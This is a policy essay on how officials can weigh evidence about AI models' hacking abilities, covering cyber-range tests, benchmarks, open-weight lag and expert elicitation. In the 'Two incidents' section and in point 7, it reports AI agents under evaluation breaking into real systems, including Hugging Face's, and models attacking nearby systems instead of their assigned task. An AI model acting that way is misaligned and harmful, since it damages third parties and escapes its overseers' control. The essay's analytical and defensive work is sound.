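Some testers have started to include an active defender. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes Dynamic Cyber Ranges, in which an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. The company says that advanced models now solve more than 75 per cent of traditional capture-the-flag tests, and that such tests can't show how an attacking AI would cope with a defender that reacts at machine speed. In the company's experiments, the defending AI blocked some attacks, but others succeeded.

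Alias Robotics, a security company, concludes that static tests "severely underestimate real-world risk". For a well-defended network, static tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because attacking is easier when nobody responds. They might underestimate it for other reasons, such as a small token budget, but adding a defender to the test wouldn't correct that.

An official who can commission a test should ask for the same model to attack the same network with the defender switched on and then off, using the same number of runs and the same budget each time. If the model succeeded in all twelve runs with the defender off but only three with it on, that would be a good argument for spending money on monitoring. If it still succeeded in eleven with the defender on, the money might be better spent elsewhere.

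The simulated defender also has to resemble one that a company could use in practice. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An AI defender in a simulation can shut down every suspicious machine without consequences, but a hospital can't let it do that. Testers should count the legitimate work that the defender interrupts as well as the attacks it stops.

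### Reading a test result

An official doesn't need to understand the attack to ask useful questions about a test.

1. Where did the model start, and what did the testers tell it? A model that starts inside a network has skipped part of the attack. Hints matter too, as with the small models that Aisle told where to look.

2. Which defences were running, and did anyone respond? The word "hardened" isn't enough. The testers should give the date of the latest patches, list any protections they switched off, and say what happened when the model set off an alarm.

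3. How many runs were there, and on how many networks? A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still win twelve runs in a row about once in twenty tries. More importantly, all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were on one network. If that network had a single overlooked weakness, the model could have found it twelve times. One run on each of twelve different networks would say more about the danger to companies in general.

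4. How much could the model spend? A failure on a small budget is weak evidence of safety, and AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or tokens. A cheap success is more worrying. KBY Technologies argues that a median cost of $168 is unlikely to deter a motivated attacker, although that figure doesn't include the cost of getting a model without safeguards.

5. Who built the test, and what do they gain from the result? SpecterOps sells simulated networks for testing AI, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's thanks for its work on earlier ranges. The firm benefits if governments want more such tests, whichever way the results go. A more practical concern is that one firm's designers may repeat the same mistakes from range to range. A different firm could look for these before the next test.

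6. Did a weaker model fail? If every model passes, the test may simply be easy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are some of the best evidence that Zero Energy was difficult and that the newer models can do something new. All three models came from OpenAI, however, so the test doesn't show how other companies' models compare.

7. Which version did the testers use, and did it stay inside the test? The two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model's name isn't enough. In the summer of 2026, according to Martin, models from four AI companies got into real systems while testers were evaluating them, so testers should confirm that a model succeeded within the simulated network.

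8. Did people try the same task? AISI's estimate of 20 hours for a human expert on The Last Ones gives some idea of what the model's success is worth, but it doesn't measure uplift, which requires a comparison between attackers with and without the model.

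## Evidence from real software and real attacks

A simulated network can only resemble a real one, but the makers of a popular web browser can confirm that a flaw in it is real. Attacks on real organisations also provide evidence, since some victims eventually report them, though both kinds of evidence are easy to misread.

### How Epoch AI judged the Mythos dispute

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used public evidence to judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. An official's staff could have done much of this work, because it required no access to the model.

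Epoch AI assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately because the evidence for each was different. For exploiting, it combined scores from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, into one index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is less certain than the finding that both were ahead of the trend.

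Combining benchmarks involves judgement calls, such as what to count as a perfect score. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI combined, contains 898 real flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent could let an attacker run code of their choice under the test's conditions. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 per cent as a perfect score, and reported that any figure from 50 per cent upwards led to similar results. Officials do not need to understand the exploits to ask whether changing an assumption like this would change the results.

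Epoch AI also found that some people in the dispute had been talking about different models. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. That was true of an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which testers had used for some of the benchmarks, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks also hid the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

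The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, because models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark of that skill. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's credits had also helped to pay for a bigger search, which finds more flaws even if the model is no better. Separating the effect of the model from that of the bigger search would require giving an older model the same code and the same budget.

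The software tool curl provided a harder test. It is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had so few flaws left that even a far better model would have found little. Either way, the result is mildly reassuring about software that people have searched this thoroughly, though it comes from one project.

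Epoch AI also cited Aisle's test, in which small open models recognised several of Anthropic's showcased flaws after Aisle showed them where to look. That help would matter less if defenders could afford to run a cheap model on every part of a program, but they would then have to deal with false alarms. If a program has 1,000 parts and the model wrongly flags one in ten, somebody has to check about 100 false reports. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Epoch AI thought having fewer false alarms might matter more in practice than any advantage in finding flaws.

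Anthropic's claim of a "leap" was therefore well supported for exploiting flaws, while the sceptics had a reasonable case on finding them.

### OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, it cited benchmark scores and work by experts. The main benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to build an exploit with the standard protections switched on. The highest level of success is running code of the attacker's choice.

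OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent. In July, the best models had achieved that highest outcome on an average of only 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

But the software flaws used in ExploitBench were already public, so Astra's training data might have included discussions of them, or even the exploits. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 per cent on this test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

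Memory may not explain the whole drop. ExploitBench uses flaws that its designers knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code, but some of the newer flaws may not. Still, 39 per cent is the better guide to what Astra could do with a flaw that became public last week. OpenAI says that score was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's. While working on the newer set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can judge whether they are genuine.

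Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw, but the first condition for the Critical rating requires it to find unknown flaws in many hardened systems. To assess that ability, OpenAI relied on expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

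The browser result addresses Gary Marcus's complaint that the sandbox had been off in the tests announced in April. It is also the most direct evidence that a model can defeat hardened software. But it comes from OpenAI, which built the model, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the browser, the operating system, the number of attempts or any outside reviewer. One browser and one operating system also may not count as "many" systems. Experts led the assessments, and the condition rules out human intervention, so an official should ask exactly what the experts did.

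### An outside test on real systems

The security company Irregular, whose scores for individual skills suggested that Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, also tested Astra on real products. In the test, described in *FrontierCyber*, Irregular sets up a current product, such as a phone, a database or a browser, and gives the model a goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model proves that it succeeded by finding a hidden code that it can get only by reaching the goal.

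This design avoids most of the problem with memory, because nobody knows the answers to most of the challenges in advance. But Irregular therefore has to guess how hard each challenge is. The table shows the success rates from the assessment of Astra that Irregular carried out with OpenAI.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
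| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. The totals are more reliable. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and its predecessor solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One of these flaws, in a database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

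Irregular's results support the claims that Astra can find unknown flaws in real software and exploit them, but they don't confirm OpenAI's browser result. The model Irregular tested ran code through a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, and a full attack would have needed another flaw to get past it. Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two companies may have used different products, budgets or amounts of human help. Officials should regard Astra's ability to exploit real software as well established. They should regard its ability to defeat the best-protected software as plausible but supported mainly by OpenAI's own account, until OpenAI names the products or their makers confirm the flaws.

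FrontierCyber also doesn't test whether a model can avoid setting off alarms. Irregular lists that only as a possible extension.

### Linux and Firefox in November

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, to a small group of approved customers. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. That is 5.7 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote exploits for 166 with the same research tools. The run cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, or about $1,270 per exploited flaw.

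*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves roughly 630 that were not. All 948 exploits also require the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine, as did Mythos Preview's successful Linux exploits in April. They would help an intruder with that access take over a server, but they don't show that a stranger could get in from the internet.

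OpenAI also tested remote attacks on server software. On a benchmark it built from flaws in three widely used products, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks. The version of Astra for approved defenders refused every task, so its score shows only that its safeguards worked. An official comparing models should always ask whether a low score means the model failed the tasks or refused them.

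GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The standard version of ExploitGym switches off the usual protections, so these scores provide less evidence about hardened systems than they might seem to.

The Firefox results are easier to check. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that all the figures came from OpenAI, but it also reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified 81 previously unknown flaws as high severity and began issuing fixes, which it had no reason to do unless the flaws were real. Another outlet reported that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security notes for Firefox 159. Those notes are public, so an official's staff can check for the credit.

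### From a fix to an exploit

There is also good evidence that models can exploit flaws soon after a fix comes out. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned eight into exploits that ran an attacker's code. It also built eight exploits from 21 Windows kernel fixes that gave an ordinary user full control, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code. Axios reported that the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours.

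In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. This independently supports Anthropic's similar finding, and other researchers can repeat the test without asking a company for access.

Epoch AI used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Because of this delay, even a hardened system whose owner installs every update immediately can be open to attack for a few days. The software's maker can shorten the delay, but the system's owner can't.

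Attackers can already move faster than most organisations patch. According to Digital Today, which cites Google's M-Trends 2026 report, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another product, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Neither case proves that the attackers used AI, since skilled people can sometimes work that quickly without it.

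### Two incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers broke into a few of them, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and the model's actions, which victims rarely can. This makes its account valuable, but the account is hard to check because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other investigators use to recognise an attacker. The report is good evidence that capable attackers had started using AI for most of the work. It provides little evidence about hardened systems, because readers don't know how well the targets were protected. The low success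 rate could mean that most of the defences held, that the models of 2025 were too weak, or that Anthropic stopped the group before it finished.

It is also uncertain how much AI helped the attackers. A state's hackers could presumably have broken into a few of those organisations without it. AI may mainly have let a small team attack thirty at once.

In July 2026, AI agents running the ExploitGym test for OpenAI compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The systems were real, and no criminal was directing the agents. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting what happened. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can break into at least some real companies without a person choosing the target.

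The Hugging Face incident doesn't show how often the agents would succeed, because failed attempts may not have been reported. An official would also need to know which protections the agents had to overcome, and whether anyone at Hugging Face could have stopped them sooner. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It later tested whether models would attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. That result is reassuring about what Astra does unprompted, but it doesn't reduce what a malicious user could do with a copy that had no safeguards.

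### What a constant share means

Officials need counts to judge whether attacks are becoming more common, because single incidents can't show a trend. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported figures from the security company VulnCheck in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

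Although the share stayed constant, the number of flaws exploited has at least roughly doubled if the share applies to each year's newly recorded flaws. The total for 2025 was below 50,000, and 1.4 per cent of that is fewer than 700, whereas 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400. Even if rounding hid a fall in the share from 1.5 to 1.3 per cent, the number would have risen from under 750 to more than 1,300.

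Attackers seem to have kept pace with the defenders. If AI had only helped defenders to find and record flaws that attackers would never have used, the number exploited would have stayed below 700, and the share would have fallen to 0.7 per cent or less. One likely reason attackers kept pace is that they can use the defenders' fixes to find the flaws.

This may also explain a disagreement about whether exploitation is rising. By 3 November, British experts had reportedly seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in AI's abilities. Someone who tracks the share would see no change, while someone who counts exploited flaws would see a large increase. An official who hears that exploitation is "stable" should ask whether the speaker means the share or the count.

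The count still doesn't measure harm, because attackers may use one flaw against ten thousand companies and another against only one. Investigators may also have become better at noticing exploitation, which would raise the count even if attacks had not increased. But attackers may yet exploit some of the flaws recorded in recent weeks, so the figure for 2026 will probably grow.

The increase also isn't evidence that AI can break into hardened systems. As Axios notes, most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. VulnCheck's total would be much more useful if it separated flaws that attackers used before a fix was available, within a week of the fix, and later. A rise in the last group would mean that slow patching had become more dangerous, while a rise in the first would mean that even careful organisations were at greater risk.

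### Why the lack of a disaster proves little

Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Anyone can check the second claim, but the absence of a catastrophe is evidence against a danger only to the extent that a catastrophe would have been likely if the danger were real.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model would cause a large, visible rise in attacks if criminals had it. If the model is harmless, the chance of seeing no such rise over the next few months is 90 per cent, since attacks sometimes surge for other reasons. If it is dangerous but criminals can't get it, the chance is perhaps 88 per cent. After a few months without such a rise, the official should lower the estimate from 50 to 49 per cent.

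Limited access was the main reason to expect few AI-enabled attacks in 2026. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave versions of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Most criminals had to use a weaker model or get past the safeguards.

Evidence from real software and real attacks also arrives late. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and some never report it. Annual statistics, such as the FBI's loss figures, come out later still. Epoch AI's count of flaws for May was still incomplete in June because organisations take time to record what they find.

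Attacks can also be hard to attribute to AI. A company that investigates a break-in can often tell which flaw the attacker used, but an exploit written by a model may look just like one written by a person. Attackers could therefore be using AI in a growing share of attacks without anyone being able to prove it.

Finally, a warning can lead people to prevent the harm it describes. Mozilla has fixed flaws that attackers might otherwise have found, and Anthropic's partners had months to search their own code. If those efforts worked, we would see much the same result as if the danger had never existed. But if someone attributes every quiet month to better defence and every attack to AI, no event could count as evidence against their claim.

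### When attackers will have similar models

How long access limits delay attackers depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag by comparing open models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performed like a model released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

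CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months. The three organisations used partly different tests, so their rough agreement gives some support to their findings.

The table applies AISI's range to three closed models.

| Closed model | Announced or released | Open equivalent after four months | Open equivalent after seven months |
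|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Early January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Early March 2027 | Early June 2027 |

These dates assume that open models will repeat the sudden jumps as well as the steady progress. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they instead followed the earlier trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level between March and June 2027, about seven months later than the dates in the table.

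The evidence so far is mixed. In June, Tom Uren argued in his Lawfare security newsletter that access limits no longer mattered much (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren, 2026). That was premature. A month later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight and was better than GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the highest outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. But it took over AISI's simpler company network in one of ten attempts and completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6. By October, GLM 5.3 was writing working Firefox exploits. Epoch AI estimates that GLM 5.3 matched the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April at the latest. That is too close to the release of Mythos Preview to show whether open models had caught up with it.

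Rivals with closed models can catch up sooner. In April, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills. OpenAI released Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench, just under five months later. Officials should remember this when Anthropic estimates how much time a restriction will gain.

Neither cost nor built-in refusals will delay attackers much once they have an open model. AISI calculated that a full attempt at its simpler company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI's testers met few refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Nobody can withdraw a model once people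 have downloaded it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly abusing open models whose safeguards have been removed.

### When a quiet year would be strong evidence

Once criminals have had such a model for a year, the lack of a visible rise in attacks will be much stronger evidence that it is not dangerous. In the earlier example, suppose that by then the chance of seeing no rise would be only 20 per cent with a dangerous model, but still 90 per cent with a harmless one. A year without a visible rise would lower the official's probability that the model is dangerous from 50 to 18 per cent. Based on AISI's range, a year of open access to a model like Astra would end between January and April 2028, which is too late for most decisions about today's models.

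One way for officials to get useful evidence sooner is to track break-ins at two groups of similar organisations: those that patch within days and restrict access, and those that don't. If break-ins rise only in the second group, AI is making ordinary attacks faster, and quick patching and restricted access still work. If they rise equally in both, these measures protect less than they used to. The comparison wouldn't require proof that a particular attacker had used AI. Because both groups face the same attackers, it would also help show whether a low number of break-ins reflects better defence or a lack of danger.

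The organisations would have to report break-ins in the same way, since careful companies probably notice more of them. It would also be best to start counting before open models reach Astra's level, which could be as early as January 2027, so that figures from before and after can be compared.

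## From conflicting testimony to a decision

Suppose that in December 2026 an official has to decide whether to impose two rules on a country's 40 water companies for the coming year. The first would make them install security fixes on internet-facing machines within three days, instead of the month they now take. The second would make them cut nearly every link between their office networks and the control networks that run their pumps and treatment works. Five of the official's ten advisers point to AISI's Zero Energy test and say AI will soon get through almost any defence. The other five say little has changed for companies with a competent security team. This case and its figures are illustrative.

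### Turning the dispute into quantities

The official can't weigh either statement against a cost, because neither gives a date, a kind of system or an amount of damage. Adding a word such as "likely" wouldn't help much. The engineer and policy researcher M. Granger Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that when senior advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers to such words, the lowest probability that one adviser would call "likely" was about ten thousand times the lowest that another would.

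The official therefore asks:

> How many millions of pounds will intrusions into these 40 companies' control networks cost in total during 2027 if criminals and foreign states use whatever AI models they can get, and the companies keep patching and monitoring as they do now?

This fixes the period, the systems, the attackers and the level of defence. Scientists have answered similar questions about the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the classical model was a key aid to decisions during the long eruption. In one example from Aspinall's *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (2013), the panel estimated a 34 per cent probability, with a range from 6 to 66, that, given conditions at the time, the first significant development within a year would be a new flow of lava.

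The rules also need definitions, since "isolation" could mean unplugging a cable or changing a setting. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* notes that experts on a panel about two flame retardants had different ideas of what counted as a policy action, and that this could have influenced their answers.

Morgan also questions whether anyone has much skill at predicting human behaviour, and the cost depends partly on how many attackers choose to target water companies. So the official also asks for a more technical estimate: the percentage of attempts in which the strongest model on sale would take over a typical company's control network, starting from one employee's stolen login, while the security team responds. The panel must also estimate how much of the loss each rule would prevent, because the decision depends on that as much as on the danger.

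### Asking what would change each side's mind

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand how they will interpret the result. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About a third reported a change of belief, about a quarter reported none, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

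The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. Neither group's estimate changed much during the project, and they expected one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The questions also had to be worded carefully. One reader of the institute's post couldn't tell whether a question required an AI to break into secured computing clusters or do something much easier.

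Longer discussion may not help either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side's views changed much after four months of argument with incentives to persuade.

The official has an easier task, because the two groups don't have to agree about the danger, only on a result that would lead them to the same decision. The groups should not choose a test just because everyone can predict its outcome. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that such compromises can produce tests of peripheral matters. For example, both groups could forecast a model's score on hacking puzzles, but the sceptics' case rests on security teams, so the test has to include a security team.

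Suppose the groups settle on a test in which the strongest model on sale attacks copies of three water companies' networks while the companies' own security teams respond. They agree that the model succeeds if it takes over the control network in at least a quarter of its attempts. They define a serious loss as a total cost of £100 million or more in 2027. Each group then writes down its probabilities.

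| | Alarmed experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious loss | 80% | 15% |
| Chance that the model succeeds in the test | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious loss if it succeeds | 90% | 55% |
| Chance of a serious loss if it fails | 40% | 5% |

The official can check that each column is consistent. The sceptics give the model a 20 per cent chance of success, so their overall figure should be 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 5, which is 15 per cent. An expert whose figures don't add up in this way hasn't yet worked out how each test result would change their estimate.

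If the model succeeds in the test, the groups will still be 35 percentage points apart, but both will think a serious loss more likely than not. If the model fails, both will think a serious loss less likely than not. The test would cost £2 million and take three months, so the official doesn't order it until it is clear that the result could change the decision.

### Seed questions about cyberattacks

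The official meanwhile prepares a Cooke panel for mid-January. Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. The answer to each of the ten seed questions is therefore an amount rather than a yes or no. The answers would be available by early March.

| Seed question | Why it resembles what the official wants to know |
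|---|---|
| How many flaws will the security company VulnCheck record as newly exploited in February? | It measures how active attackers are |
| What percentage of those will attackers have exploited before a fix came out, or within three days of it? | A three-day deadline can't prevent these attacks |
| How many days will the median water company take to install January's fixes? | It describes the defences that the main question takes as given |
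| How many of the companies' machines will respond to a scan from the internet on 15 February? | Attackers can try these machines first |
| What percentage of an attack's steps did a named model complete, on average, in a test that AISI has finished but not published? | It measures how far AI can carry an intrusion through a network |
| How many hours will a named open-weight model need, at the median, to exploit 20 flaws fixed in February? | Criminals can use such a model without anyone's permission |
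| In attack exercises planned at 12 water companies, how many hours will human testers need, at the median, to get from a stolen login to the control network? | It is the same intrusion as in the technical question, without the AI |
| In those exercises, how many minutes after the first alert will the median security team disconnect a machine? | The sceptics are relying on this response |
| What percentage of staff will type their password into a fake login page in February's training exercise? | Many intrusions start with a stolen password |
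| What total will the regulator's forthcoming report give for the cost of cyberattacks on energy companies in 2026? | It uses the same unit as the main question, in a neighbouring industry |

Some of these need a further rule. For instance, if human testers never reach a control network, the analyst could count the full length of the exercise as their time.

The Great Lakes study of invasive species, which Colson and Cooke describe, used a similar design. Its 13 seed questions covered quantities such as fish catches and water costs in 2006, and official reports later supplied the answers. The experts then estimated the same quantities for 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. The official's panel must likewise compare a world with a rule to one without it.

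Ten seeds are fewer than the 15 that Hanea and Nane recommend. The official could add more by asking some of the same questions about electricity companies, although a single wave of attacks might affect both answers. Hemming and colleagues, in their study of the Great Barrier Reef, advise having at least two people who know the subject review the questions. Those reviewers can't then join the panel. Both groups should also approve the questions before anyone answers them because, as Colson and Cooke point out, people who don't think the seeds are relevant will reject the weights.

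The weights can go out of date as models improve. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally thought that changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack campaign, should trigger updates to a risk estimate. The official could follow that advice by dropping the old weights after each such event and asking the panel new seed questions.

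None of the ten seed questions is about a catastrophe, so good scores on them are a reason to trust an expert on the technical question but a weaker reason to trust the same expert on total losses. Because there is no past catastrophe to test a forecast against, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model where possible, for example by comparing its estimate of uplift with trials of novice hackers.

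### Choosing and questioning the experts

Morgan notes that an expert panel should represent every major view in the field, and that it isn't an opinion poll. Nearly everyone qualified to sit on the panel has something to gain, and excluding them would probably remove most of the people who have used the strongest models. The official can include them if they declare their interests, and can have the analyst repeat the calculation without the AI companies' staff to see how much the answer changes.

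Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, when a problem covers several specialities. Hardly anyone understands both frontier models and water treatment, so one panel could estimate how often a model would reach a water plant's control network, and another could estimate what an intruder could do to the water supply from there.

Experts with a stake in the outcome might also try to game the seeds. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke said that this was possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that he and his colleagues had suspected only one expert, in one panel, of letting business interests shape the answers. That is only mildly reassuring, since a skilful cheat might have gone unnoticed and AI companies have far more at stake than most of his experts did. To reduce the risk, the panel should exclude anyone who can see or influence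 a seed's answer, including the AISI staff who ran the unpublished test. The analyst should also compare each expert's seed answers with their answers to similar questions of interest. An expert who expects human testers to need 60 hours to reach a control network, but AI to need only minutes, may be right but should explain the difference.

Interviewers can reduce experts' overconfidence by asking for the extremes first. In Morgan's example, a colleague says the drive to the airport will take 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last because people who start with one tend not to move far enough from it. He also likes to bring a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can mention studies the expert may have overlooked.

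Secret evidence needs a separate round. Experts with security clearance can answer once from public evidence and again after a classified briefing, and the official can publish how far their answers moved without revealing why. If the briefing moves alarmed experts and sceptics in the same direction, it probably contains something important. Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which the public gets general findings and trusted technical bodies get sensitive details. An agency can also supply a secret test result as a seed, giving the answer only to the analyst. Outside reviewers can't reproduce scores based on secret seeds, so the official should publish the results with and without them.

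### Combining the answers

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose everyone in a group gives the same answer to the main question. The table shows the total cost in millions of pounds.

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of £100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 2 | 30 | 120 | 15% |
| Alarmed experts | 60 | 180 | 300 | 80% |
| Both, equally weighted | 5 | 94 | 290 | 47.5% |

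The last column comes from spreading each group's probability evenly between its quantiles. The sceptics, for example, assign a 5 per cent probability to values above £120 million and another 10 per cent to values between £100 million and £120 million.

Morgan generally prefers not to combine experts' answers. If the experts have very different ideas of how something works, he says, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. That is true here, since £94 million is about three times the sceptics' median and half the alarmed experts'. A minister who saw only the last row might think the advisers were unsure, when each group was fairly confident but disagreed with the other. The official should therefore show the minister all three rows. But somebody still has to choose, and an official who refuses to combine the answers formally will probably do so informally, by trusting one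 group more.

Morgan is firmer that nobody should combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. Suppose an attacker has to enter the office network and then cross to the control network. One expert gives each step a 20 per cent chance and another gives each step 80 per cent. Their estimates for the whole attack are therefore 4 and 64 per cent, which average 34 per cent. An analyst who averaged the steps first would get 50 per cent for each step and only 25 per cent for the whole attack. It is safer to calculate each expert's result first and then average the results.

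### Comparing the danger with the cost

Let p be the probability of a serious loss, L its size, C the cost of a rule and r the share of the loss that the rule would prevent. Without the rule, the expected loss is p × L. The rule reduces it by p × r × L, so it is worth imposing if that exceeds C, or in other words if

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose that a serious loss would average £200 million, and that the water companies can absorb smaller ones. Faster patching costs £10 million and prevents half the loss, so it is worth paying for if the probability of a serious loss is above 10 / (0.5 × 200), or 10 per cent. The sceptics put that probability at 15 per cent and the alarmed experts put it at 80 per cent, so both estimates support faster patching.

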